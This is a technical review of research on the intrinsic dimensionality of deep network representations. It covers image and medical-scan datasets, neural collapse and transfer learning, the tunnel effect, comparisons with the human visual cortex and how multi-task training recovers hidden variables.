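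In the last hidden layer, the estimated dimension ranged from about 12 in the deepest ResNet to about 25 in AlexNet, although these layers had between 512 and 4,096 units. These estimates used about 2,000 training photographs from all the categories. Networks with lower estimates also made fewer mistakes on new photographs. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the top-5 error rate, which is how often the right category is missing from a network's five best guesses.

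Two controls connect this profile to learning. In a VGG network with random weights, the estimate stayed low and nearly flat from input to output. Training raised it in the middle layers and lowered it in the last one. The late fall also depends on the images predicting their labels. When the team shuffled the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network still memorised the whole training set, but its estimate grew in the second half of the network, where it had fallen with the correct labels.

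In the last hidden layer of one VGG network, it took about 200 principal components to cover 90 per cent of the variance, while TwoNN estimated about 18 dimensions. The number of components followed much the same profile in trained and untrained networks. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that the representations lie on strongly curved surfaces. Schulte and Rügamer suggest instead that nearest-neighbour estimates mostly reflect the spread of variance over straight directions. If that were the whole explanation, training should have changed the component count as well. But Schulte and Rügamer summarised the eigenspectrum by its entropy, not by a 90 per cent cut-off, so the two results may be compatible.

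To investigate why the estimate rises at first, Ansuini and colleagues added a random brightness to each MNIST image, equal across all its pixels. This introduces one more variable, so the true dimension of the dataset cannot have gone down. The estimate for the raw images nevertheless fell from about 13 to about 3, because differences in brightness now dominated the distances between images. A network trained on the altered digits still reached about 98 per cent accuracy, and the estimate rose and then fell across its layers, which had not happened when the same network was trained on the original digits.

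*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect in general terms, explaining that the measured dimension of a surface drops to one if one coordinate is multiplied by a large enough factor. A layer that undoes this stretching will seem to add dimensions. An early rise in measured dimension may therefore only mean that the network has removed a strong but irrelevant source of variation that was hiding the others.

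In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated 16 dimensions for SphereFace, a network that represents only faces, and 19 for a ResNet that represents general photographs. Each representation had 512 units. The estimate for the face network was only slightly lower, but face recognition involves telling many people apart, which is far from a yes-or-no task.

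### Images with few dimensions are easier to learn

The dimension of a representation may depend on the images as well as on the training. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets, treating each image as a point with one coordinate per pixel value. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 of these values, but the estimate for the dataset was 43. It was 26 for CIFAR-10, 19 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 13 for MNIST. These estimates used 20 neighbours per image. With three, they fell to 26 for ImageNet and 7 for MNIST.

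To test whether dimension affects learning, the team made images whose dimension they could control. They used a generative adversarial network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a realistic picture. If all but ten of the numbers are fixed, the pictures can vary in at most ten independent ways, and the estimated dimension of basenji dog pictures made this way was near ten. The team then made sets of basenji and beagle pictures with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers and trained a ResNet to tell the breeds apart. With more free numbers, the network needed more training pictures to reach a given error rate. Changing the size of the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference.

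This is causal evidence, because Pope and colleagues set the dimension themselves. But they varied the dimension of the images, so it doesn't follow that a network would do better if its representation had fewer dimensions.

The pattern was less consistent in real datasets. When networks distinguished two randomly chosen classes, the number of examples they needed roughly increased with the estimated dimension of the data, but some of the learning curves crossed when examples were scarce. Difficulty also depends on the task. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but sorts them into 100 categories instead of ten. Its estimated dimension was slightly lower (23 against 26), yet the best accuracy at the time was 93.5 per cent, compared with 99.4 per cent for CIFAR-10.

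### Medical images have fewer dimensions but are harder

Medical scans are the most studied case of one kind of image used for one task. In *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022) estimated the number of dimensions in seven radiology datasets and gave each a yes-or-no task, such as detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays or a tumour in brain scans. These datasets tended to have fewer dimensions than datasets of natural images, meaning ordinary pictures. The estimates were 13 for knee X-rays, 14 for X-rays of bones and joints, and 20 for chest X-rays.

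With up to 2,000 training images, networks were less accurate on all three radiology tasks than at telling apart two ImageNet categories, although by the reasoning of Pope and colleagues the radiology tasks should have been easy to learn. Within each group of datasets, accuracy fell roughly linearly as dimension rose, by about 1.9 percentage points per dimension for radiology and about 0.75 for natural images.

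Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, offer an explanation for the gap. Suppose a network fits all its training images perfectly. Its error on a new image then depends on how far that image is from the nearest training image, and on how quickly the correct label can change over that distance. If N training images are spread over a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance to the nearest one shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). They call the second factor label sharpness, K. Putting the two together gives an approximate limit on the loss L for new images:

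log L ≈ −(1/d) log N + log K + constant

If the loss follows this formula, halving it takes 2^d times as many images. That is about a thousand times as many when d is 10 and a million when d is 20.

The estimate of K, based on 1,000 images, was one divided by the smallest distance between any two images with different labels. It was about 2.5 times as high for the medical datasets as for the natural ones. This makes sense because a small tumour changes the label of a breast scan but leaves most of the image unchanged, while photographs of two different kinds of object usually differ throughout.

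To test the formula, Konz and Mazurowski trained six convolutional architectures (three VGG and three ResNet) on the seven radiology datasets and four natural ones, with 500 to 1,750 training images each. The loss generally rose with dimension in both groups, and it tended to be much higher for radiology images than for natural images of similar dimension. Including label sharpness improved the formula's fit for all six architectures. A set of skin-lesion photographs, which resemble natural images in some ways and radiology images in others, gave losses between those of the two groups. Konz and Mazurowski caution that other differences between the groups could still explain the gap in loss.

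The same paper applies this reasoning to the representation in the last hidden layer and derives a second formula for the loss, with the representation's dimension in place of the data's. It then sets the two formulas equal and concludes that the representation has at most about as many dimensions as the images. The derivation is loose because both formulas are upper limits on the loss, and equating them treats them as estimates. The direction of the inequality also depends on K being below 1, and K changes with the scale of the pixel values.

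Ordinary layers cannot raise the true intrinsic dimension of the data, and the estimates mostly agree with this. Across the architectures, datasets and training-set sizes tested, the estimate was usually lower for the last layer than for the images.

### Eleven datasets with one yes-or-no task each

In a later paper, *Pre-processing and Compression*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) tracked the estimate through the layers of the same six architectures on the same eleven datasets. Each network had one binary task. For medical images the task was a diagnosis or a risk rating, and for natural images it was distinguishing two randomly chosen classes. The table gives the highest estimate in any layer, averaged over the architectures, and the depth at which it occurred, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

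| Images | Group | Peak estimate | Depth of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Natural | 39 ± 4 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Natural | 39 ± 9 | 0.65 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Natural | 26 ± 6 | 0.77 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Natural | 14 ± 3 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays | Medical | 34 ± 7 | 0.40 |
| Knee X-rays | Medical | 26 ± 4 | 0.65 |
| Breast MRI | Medical | 23 ± 5 | 0.23 |
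| Brain MRI | Medical | 21 ± 5 | 0.40 |
| Bone and joint X-rays | Medical | 21 ± 5 | 0.40 |
| Brain CT | Medical | 17 ± 3 | 0.33 |
| Prostate MRI | Medical | 6 ± 1 | 0.05 |

The peak averaged 29 ± 10 for natural images and 21 ± 8 for medical ones, at average depths of 0.57 and 0.35. Konz and Mazurowski adopt Ansuini and colleagues' explanation of the profile, that early layers separate irrelevant features from relevant ones and later layers discard the irrelevant ones. They suggest that diagnosis requires less abstract features than recognising everyday objects does, so a network can begin discarding irrelevant features sooner.

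The difference in peak height is weak evidence for a divide between medical and natural images, because the two groups overlap so much. Chest X-rays reached 34, well above house numbers and handwritten digits, and knee X-rays tied with house numbers. Of the 330 ways to pick four of the eleven datasets, 37 give a gap in average peak at least as large as the real one, in the same direction, so a random grouping would produce such a gap about one time in nine. The difference in depth is better supported, since only 15 of the 330 choices match or exceed it. Even so, much of it comes from the prostate scans, for which the estimate peaked almost at the input. Without them, the average depth for medical images is 0.40, the same as for ImageNet.

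The average peak also rose with the amount of data, from 22 to 29 for natural images and from 17 to 21 for medical ones as the training sets grew from 500 to 1,750 images. The networks were measured on their own training images, so larger sets changed both the training and the number of points used in the estimate. Either change could have caused the increase. Either way, the figures are specific to training sets of these sizes.

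The study's strongest result is a correlation of 0.89 between a dataset's peak estimate and the estimated dimension of its raw images. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, since both figures come from the same estimator and the same features of a dataset may bias both. The peak was about twice the estimate for the images, which Konz and Mazurowski attribute to a lack of pressure on the network to compress any further. But the true intrinsic dimension can't double inside a network of this kind, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong as a count of variables. The doubling is easier to understand if the early layers spread out variation that was already in the images.

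### Do the differences come from the images or the task?

Every network in the later study had one binary task, so the number of tasks cannot explain why the peak was 39 for one dataset and 6 for another. The peak correlates at 0.89 with the dimension of the raw images, which the researchers estimated without labels, so image dimension accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in peak between datasets.

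The networks trained on medical and natural images also differed in their tasks. The medical networks detected signs of disease, often small ones, while the others distinguished between two classes of object or digit. Earlier peaks in the medical networks could therefore come from the statistics of X-rays and scans, the nature of diagnosis, or both.

Konz, Gu and colleagues kept the images but changed the question for three of their seven datasets, which helps separate the effect of the task from that of the images. The tasks changed from detecting fluid around the lungs to detecting fluid inside them, from any bleeding in the brain to one particular type, and from any prostate cancer to severe cancer only. With the original questions, the smallest ResNet lost about 2.0 percentage points of accuracy per extra dimension across the seven datasets. With the new questions it lost about 1.2, and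 the loss shrank similarly in two larger ResNets. So the choice of question has a considerable effect on accuracy even when the images come from the same source. The test did not include the hidden layers, and each network was still trained on only one question.

Comparing studies does not isolate the effect of the number of categories. With ImageNet photographs, the estimated dimension peaked at about 39 in networks that separated two categories and at 100 to 120 in most of the 1,000-category networks of Ansuini and colleagues. But the two-category networks learned from 1,750 images or fewer, while the 1,000-category networks learned from the full ImageNet collection. The studies also used different estimators and different samples of photographs. Any of these differences could produce a gap of this size.

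The theory of single-task training predicts few dimensions near the output, but dimensionality usually peaks in the first half or middle of the network, where irrelevant features are still present. The peak may therefore not be the best place to look for an effect of the task. A low peak mainly indicates that the images themselves were simple.

### Narrow and broad medical models

Medical researchers increasingly start from foundation models, which are trained once on a large collection of images and then reused for many purposes. Comparing the dimensionality of these models with that of single-purpose networks on the same medical images would test the hypothesis more directly, but no published study seems to have done this. *IdEst* (2026) notes that work on intrinsic dimension in computer vision has mostly been limited to convolutional networks trained with labels.

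Two studies cover parts of the question. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) estimates dimensionality in several chest X-ray networks with the same architecture but different training datasets. On the same 3,769 X-rays, the estimates for the last layer were all far below its 1,024 units, but they varied with the training dataset and the estimator. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) compares broad models of microscope images. It uses the term "intrinsic dimensionality", but it measures how strength is spread across linear directions, which is closer to effective dimensionality.

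The best-controlled comparison of training methods measured how closely networks agreed with each other, not their dimensionality. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained networks on the same 121,135 chest X-rays in five ways. One method used labels for 13 findings, three used only the images, for example by reconstructing hidden patches, and one matched each X-ray to its written report. For each method, the team trained networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made during training, and measured how many of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Small networks trained with labels shared 6 per cent of these neighbours, compared with 41 to 65 per cent for small networks trained with the other four methods. The networks trained with labels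 still ranked second of the five in average diagnostic accuracy.

The disagreement about neighbours plausibly arises because labels leave much of the representation undetermined. Labels for thirteen findings determine which X-rays the network must be able to separate, but not how it should arrange X-rays with the same findings. In a network close to neural collapse, X-rays with the same findings would lie almost at the same point, and tiny accidental differences would determine which were nearest. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that training on labels preserves fewer features, but it doesn't establish this, because two high-dimensional representations could disagree about neighbours just as much.

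*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025), a study outside medicine, comes closer to comparing broad and narrow training. It examines networks that turn a location on Earth into a set of features. Broadly pretrained networks with a higher estimated dimension did better on later prediction tasks, while in features learned for one particular task, a lower estimate went with better performance. This is what the hypothesis predicts, although the evidence is correlational. A point on the Earth's surface has only two coordinates, so any estimate above two must reflect how the features spread out, not the number of input variables.

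### Does a lower dimension make a network more accurate?

Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the last-layer estimate can be used instead of testing a network on new images. That may be reasonable for networks like the 14 they studied, but the correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension would improve a network. These networks differed in depth, width and design, and a better design could both raise accuracy and lower the estimate. Similarly, in the shuffled-label experiment, the labels determined both whether the network could generalise and whether its later layers compressed.

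Other results show that lower dimensionality does not always go with better performance. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension of the last layer fell early and then gradually rose, without much overfitting. The medical datasets had fewer dimensions than most natural ones but produced higher losses. The collapsed regression networks of Dong and colleagues also did worse on new data.

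The most direct test is to reduce the dimension and measure accuracy. Gong and colleagues trained an additional network to compress each 512-unit representation to its estimated intrinsic dimension. At 19 dimensions, accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories fell from 83.4 to 77.0 per cent. At 16 dimensions, the share of true face matches recognised fell from 71 to 60 per cent, with the system set to accept 0.1 per cent of false matches. Either the compression was imperfect or the estimates missed features that the tasks needed. A network trained from the start with so few dimensions might have done better.

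## What does a single-task network lose when it is given a new task?

A network trained on one task may lose features that the task doesn't need but a new one does. Researchers usually test for this with linear probing, in which they freeze the network and fit a new linear readout to its activity on the new task. This shows how useful the existing representation is for that task. Fine-tuning, which continues to train the network's own weights, is an easier test to pass because it can rebuild missing features.

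How well a new readout can recover a feature depends on how strongly training suppressed it. In the linear network with ten features, the label was x₁, and the weights for x₂ kept a length of about 0.03. If the next task requires x₂ and the units have no noise, a new readout can recover x₂ exactly by multiplying the faint signal by about 33. With noise, the readout needs many more examples and may still fail. If weight decay has shrunk the weights for x₂ to zero, no readout can recover it.

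### Neural collapse and transfer

Transfer is the use of features learned on one task to perform another. Complete neural collapse, in which all images of a class share one point in the last layer, would make some transfers impossible. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran imagine a network that sorts ten kinds of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If every image lands on one of two points, a readout can give only two answers, so it can correctly name at most two of the ten kinds, an accuracy of 20 per cent.

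Real networks do not collapse this fully on new images, so Hui and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 photographs and saved copies during training. They then fine-tuned each copy to name all eight kinds. Copies with stronger collapse on the original training images ended up less accurate. They found the same result in a small network that first learned to tell odd digits from even and then to name the digits. But the saved copies differed in how long they had trained, so the experiment can't separate collapse from other effects of long training.

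Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse helps transfer. They measure it for a pair of classes with the ratio

V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class averages)

Two classes that each have a variance of 1, with averages 2 apart, give V = 0.25. V approaches zero as the variance within each class shrinks or the averages move apart. When V is small, a few examples are enough to estimate each class average, and choosing the nearest average rarely gives a wrong answer. For k classes with n examples each, the expected error is provably at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). This limit is loose: with five classes and five examples of each, it is uninformative unless V is below about 0.013, because above that it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate.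 Much tighter limits hold if the activity within each class follows a bell curve.

Galanti and colleagues argue for transfer by treating whole classes as data points. A network trained on many images usually classifies new images of the same kind accurately. By similar reasoning, a network that forms tight clusters for many classes should also form them for new classes, if the old and new classes come from the same distribution. To test this, they trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and fitted readouts to five new classes, with a handful of examples of each. Networks trained on more classes formed tighter clusters for the new classes and classified them more accurately.

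The two findings are compatible because they concern collapse on different labels. Hui and colleagues measured collapse on the old labels, and their new task divided the old classes, so collapse had pulled together the images that the new task had to separate. In the other study, the new classes did not overlap with the old ones, and the helpful collapse was within the new classes. Its results for the old classes agree with those of Hui and colleagues, since networks trained on fewer classes collapsed more strongly on those classes and did worse on new ones.

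The geometry of collapse may explain why the number of classes matters so much. When collapse is complete, the network's representations of its training images lie on a line after training on two classes but span 59 dimensions after training on 60. If a network places a new kind of image by its resemblance to the old classes, it has far more ways to tell two new kinds apart in 59 dimensions than in one.

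Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, compared collapse on old and new data. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 with varying amounts of image alteration, then measured collapse on CIFAR-10, whose classes were new to the networks. Networks with stronger collapse on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on four new tasks, and the relationship was nearly linear. On the original training images, weaker collapse went with better transfer, but only up to a point that differed between experiments. Beyond that point, the classes became less distinct. An untrained network, the extreme case, shows almost no collapse, but its features are poor.

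Collapse on the new data is therefore the better guide for choosing a network. But it is partly another measure of success on the new task, because a linear readout needs tight, well-separated clusters. It doesn't explain how a network came to have features that suit a task it was never trained on.

### The tunnel effect

Compression in the last layer would matter less if researchers could simply read from an earlier one. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, tested this by fitting a linear readout at every layer. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a readout at the seventh layer already reached 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. They call the remaining layers the tunnel. These layers added little accuracy, but they reduced the rank of the representation to roughly ten, the number of classes. (The rank here is the number of components with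 at least a thousandth of the strength of the largest.)

The team then fitted readouts for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel, and it fell along with the rank across the tunnel's layers. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels. Adding images without adding classes did not change the tunnel's length.

In a second experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which reduced its accuracy on the first five from 92 to 51 per cent. Fitting a new readout after the tunnel raised this to only 56 per cent, but fitting one before the tunnel raised it to 74 per cent. The earlier layers had therefore kept enough information to recover more than half of the lost accuracy.

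Tunnels depend heavily on the training data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks, most of them on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. For each network, they used eight new datasets to compare readouts at the last hidden layer and the best layer. On average across the datasets, the last hidden layer retained less than 80 per cent of the best layer's accuracy in 39 networks, and 95 per cent or more in only four.

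Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share retained from 64 to 78 per cent. Spreading a fixed total of 10,000 training images over 100 categories instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, while changing the number of images per category had a relatively small effect. Larger images and shallower networks also helped. Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks that others had trained on the full ImageNet collection. They found no tunnel in most of them and only a weak one in the two ResNet-50s.

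They also repeated the experiment with two successive tasks, using ImageNet-100 at full resolution, and got the opposite result. A readout after the tunnel recovered 57 per cent accuracy on the original categories, compared with 52 per cent for one before it. So the advice to read from before the tunnel may apply mainly to networks trained on small images with few categories. A network trained for a yes-or-no diagnosis has only two categories, so it probably has a long tunnel, but neither study tested medical images.

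### Can a network avoid the loss?

If collapse causes poor transfer, reducing it should help. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) split a network into an encoder followed by a short projector. During training on ImageNet-100, an extra penalty pushed each image's activity in the encoder away from that of its nearest neighbour, which works against collapse. The projector had fixed weights chosen to encourage collapse. The researchers then fitted readouts for eight new datasets. The table gives the average percentage of errors.

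| Architecture | Ordinary network | Encoder of modified network | Projector of modified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.5 | 41.9 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 63.1 |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.7 | 52.6 | 63.5 |

The less collapsed encoder transferred much better than the projector in all three cases. The modified networks, which kept more features, also stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary ones on the original categories. However, the more collapsed projector was better than the encoder at detecting images that belonged to none of the training categories, because such images fell outside its tight clusters.

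The gain over ordinary networks is less convincing. It was large for VGG17, small for ResNet-18 and almost zero for ViT-Tiny. The modified networks also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activity across a batch of images, with group normalisation, which rescales it within each image. When Harun and colleagues put batch normalisation back into the modified VGG17, its error rose to 52.0 per cent, higher than the ordinary network's. Its encoder was still less collapsed than the ordinary network's by their measure, so weaker collapse alone doesn't guarantee better transfer.

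### Fine-tuning and the power law

Another way to see what a task removes is to start with a network trained without labels and then train it on one task. Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome*, did this with a ResNet-18. They first trained it on ImageNet-100 with Barlow Twins, a form of self-supervised training that makes two altered copies of each image. The loss falls when each output of the network has the same value for both copies and when different outputs are uncorrelated. They then recorded the last layer's activity for 10,000 images. Its eigenspectrum followed a power law closely, with an r² above 0.9 at every stage they checked. (An r² of 1 would be a perfect straight line on logarithmic axes.)

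Next, they fine-tuned the whole network to classify images from either ImageNet-100 or CIFAR-10. Accuracy improved over that of a readout from the frozen network, by at least 5 per cent on ImageNet-100 and by about 20 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fit to a power law got worse in both cases.

Ghosh and colleagues explain this with a theoretical argument about the hidden factors that generate an image, such as an object's identity, position and orientation. If training is complete and the network is large enough, its representation should contain the factors that the loss rewards. Training with labels rewards only the factors that the task needs, so the representation's variance should be high for those factors and drop sharply beyond them. Barlow Twins rewards every factor that survives the alterations. Natural images probably have many such factors, so the variance should decline gradually.

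However, a network can lose the power law without losing dimensions, and Ghosh and colleagues give no dimension counts for the fine-tuned networks. Three idealised spectra for the last layer of a ResNet-18, which has 512 units, illustrate the difference. The first follows a power law with α = 1. The other two represent complete neural collapse, with equal variance in 99 directions for ImageNet-100 or in 9 for CIFAR-10, and none elsewhere. The table compares their effective dimensionality with their effective rank, a related measure that Ghosh and colleagues use. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, and it gives more weight to small components than effective dimensionality does. For the cigar-shaped cloud with eigenvalues (8, 1, 1), the effective rank is 1.9 and the effective dimensionality is 1.5.

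| Idealised spectrum | Effective dimensionality | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with α = 1 | 28 | 117 |
| Complete collapse, 100 categories | 99 | 99 |
| Complete collapse, 10 categories | 9 | 9 |

If a network went from the power law to complete collapse on 100 categories, its effective dimensionality would more than triple and its effective rank would fall slightly. With 10 categories, both would fall steeply. Real fine-tuned networks probably lie between the power law and complete collapse, so a poor power-law fit does not show whether their dimensionality rose or fell.

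The experiment also compared training with and without labels, rather than training on one task and on many. It didn't include another task after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the networks had become worse at anything.

### The same analysis in the human brain

In the other half of their study, Ghosh and colleagues apply this analysis to the human ventral visual cortex, a series of areas that supports object recognition. The data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed about 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue as an indirect sign of neural activity.

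Because fMRI is noisy, the researchers used cross-validated principal component analysis. This method finds the principal components in the responses to one showing of the photographs, then measures how much of the variation along each component recurs when the photographs are shown again.

In most areas, the spectrum followed a power law reasonably well, with α close to 1. The fit was poor, with an r² below 0.6, in some higher areas (the presubiculum, the prostriate area, and TE1 and TE2 in the temporal lobe). Ghosh and colleagues see a parallel with the fine-tuned networks and suggest these areas have become specialised.

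Effective rank rose along the cortical hierarchy, and the areas without a power law did not have fewer dimensions. The correlation between an area's effective rank and its position in the hierarchy was 0.69, though the researchers inferred the positions from stained tissue from a single brain. If the higher areas are specialised, then more specialised areas of the brain have more dimensions, which is the reverse of what the simple hypothesis predicts for a single task.

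Noise could explain part of both results. Cross-validation removes the average effect of noise, but the variances of weak components still scatter around their true values, which worsens a straight-line fit and can raise the effective rank by making weak components look stronger. Signals from parts of the temporal lobe are often weak because air in the nearby ear canals and sinuses distorts the scanner's magnetic field. The threshold for a good fit was much lower than the values found in the self-supervised network. The study did not test which tasks the higher areas perform, so their specialisation is an interpretation of the spectra.

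### Networks trained on faces or objects

The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces. To find out whether this specialisation has computational advantages, Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained two networks with the same architecture, one to identify people from their faces and the other to categorise objects. According to *A tale of two lexica*, a later study of word recognition, each network performed worse on the other's task than the network trained for that task.

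Dobs and colleagues also trained a network on both face and object recognition. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the network processed both tasks together in its early stages but separated into face and object parts later on, though nothing in its design required this. Apparently, only the early features served both tasks.

Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023), in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, found that a network trained on faces was a worse foundation for making fine distinctions between cars than a network trained broadly on objects. One might expect the opposite from the expertise hypothesis, which holds that the brain's face mechanisms are general machinery for telling similar things apart, so that a car enthusiast could use them for cars.

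These results depend little on how many dimensions a network has and more on which features those dimensions represent. A follow-up, *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025), used training sets of 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. By the rule for complete collapse, the face-trained network's last layer would have 1,713 dimensions, about four times the object-trained network's 422, yet the face-trained network would still be the worse choice for cars.

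It is also unclear whether the face-trained network discarded object features or never learned them. Hui and colleagues trained their network on all eight kinds of animal and vehicle, so it could have learned features that distinguish them. The face-trained network had no objects to learn from. It differed from the object-trained network in both training images and task, and either difference could explain its poor performance on objects.

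The range of training images can matter even when the task stays the same. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* examines networks trained only on upright faces of White adults. Like many people, these networks recognise upright faces better than inverted ones and White faces better than Asian ones. The paper also cites studies in which networks trained on inverted faces did better on inverted faces, and networks trained on Asian faces did better on Asian ones. All of these networks were trained to identify people, so the difference must come from the images.

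A network may lose little when the images stay the same and only the task changes. *Challenging the Classical View* reports that networks trained to recognise facial expressions also came to represent identity, and that networks trained on identity came to represent expressions. These representations improved from layer to layer, which did not happen in untrained networks. The result comes from simple networks and may not hold for every architecture, but it conflicts with the idea that training on one label suppresses all other information. The linear network with ten features could not behave like this, because its features varied independently and each had its own weights. In photographs of faces, the shape of the mouth gives information about both identity and expression, so a network that amplifies it for one task also makes it available for the other.

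## Does training on more tasks add dimensions?

The face and object networks differed in their training images as well as their tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of tasks. A cleaner test trains networks on the same inputs and varies only the number of tasks.

In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of this test on three collections of artificial images, each generated from a short list of known factors such as an object's shape and position. For each collection they created ten tasks, each of which was to predict a number that depended on the factors in a complicated, randomly chosen way. They trained one network on all ten tasks and ten others on one task each.

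The multi-task network separated the factors more cleanly than even the best single-task network by most of the standard measures Maziarka and colleagues used. They also trained decoders to rebuild the images from each kind of representation. Images rebuilt from the multi-task network closely resembled the originals, while those rebuilt from a single-task network were very poor, so the extra tasks had preserved information that single-task training lost. But the researchers did not count dimensions, and they found no consistent sign that cleaner separation improved performance on the tasks.

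### Five hidden variables and up to ten tasks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, varied the number of tasks and examined the shape of the resulting representation. Five hidden variables defined each stimulus, as colour and shape might define a berry. They trained a first network to turn these five numbers into a scrambled code and to spread activity over as many dimensions as possible without losing information. The code's effective dimensionality was about 190, and each stimulus activated only about 4 per cent of its units.

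This scrambled code then stayed fixed and served as the input to a second network, which had to perform a set of yes-or-no tasks. Each task split the five-dimensional space of hidden variables in two with a randomly placed flat boundary, and the network had to output which side the stimulus was on.

After training on one task, the last hidden layer collapsed onto a single dimension, as the linear network with ten features did. After training on two tasks, two dimensions dominated the layer, corresponding to combinations of the hidden variables. With ten tasks, the layer came close to an orderly copy of all five variables. Johnston and Fusi report that the representation becomes fully abstract once there are at least as many tasks as hidden variables.

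They tested for abstraction by fitting linear readouts on stimuli from one half of the space and trying them on the other half. One kind of readout performed a new yes-or-no task, and the other predicted the value of a hidden variable. Predicting the value is the stricter test, because a slight bend in the representation can make the prediction inaccurate without moving a stimulus across the yes-or-no boundary. On the scrambled input, both kinds of readout worked well in the half where they were fitted and much worse in the other.

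A fully abstract code for five variables needs only five dimensions. Training on more tasks therefore gave the network's representation more dimensions than single-task training did, but far fewer than the 190 in its input. So multi-task training can expand a representation relative to a single-task network while compressing it relative to the input.

The result held when most of the tasks had little to do with the hidden variables, and when the network learned from rewards instead of correct answers. Johnston and Fusi suggest that the abstract codes neuroscientists have recorded in brain areas such as the prefrontal cortex may arise in the same way, because animals have to perform many tasks.

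### Why enough tasks recover the hidden variables

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, proved that under certain conditions, a handful of yes-or-no tasks force a network to represent the exact values of several variables. This happens because the network receives noisy observations and has to output a probability for each answer, and that probability depends on how far the stimulus is from the boundary between yes and no.

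Suppose a stimulus has two hidden coordinates, and the network receives four observations of it, each with noise of standard deviation 0.2, so the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the correct probability that the first coordinate is above zero is 84 per cent, its average must be about one standard deviation above zero, or 0.1. If the probability for the second coordinate is 97.7 per cent, its average must be about 0.2. The two probabilities therefore determine both averages, and the answer to any other task follows from them. For example, the probability that the coordinates add up to more than 0.25 is about 64 per cent.

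In general, each task gives one equation:

c·μ = b + (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p)

Here μ is the best estimate of the hidden variables, c is the unit vector perpendicular to the task's boundary, and b is the boundary's distance from the origin. The noise has standard deviation σ, t is the number of observations, p is the probability the network outputs, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With D hidden variables, μ has D unknowns, so D tasks are enough to determine it if their boundaries face in independent directions. With fewer tasks, at least one direction in the hidden space has no effect on any answer, so the network doesn't have to represent it.

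According to the theorem, any system that outputs the correct probabilities for at least D such tasks must encode the best estimate of all D variables. If the output units have the usual S-shaped response, a linear readout can recover the estimate. When there are many more tasks than variables and the boundaries are placed at random, the directions that represent different variables are also at right angles to one another.

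The argument depends on noise because, without it, every correct probability is 0 or 1, which indicates the side of the boundary but not the distance from it. More noise can also compensate for fewer tasks. Vafidis and colleagues found that networks trained on three tasks with extra noise could represent the variables as well as networks trained on about twelve tasks with less noise.

In their main experiment, they trained recurrent networks on stimuli with two hidden variables, which a fixed transformation scrambled before they reached the network. They fitted a linear readout of the two variables on three quadrants of the hidden space and tested it on the fourth. Across five networks, the median r² was 0.96, where 1 means perfect prediction. A readout fitted on all four quadrants scored only slightly higher, at 0.97, so the representation was almost fully abstract.

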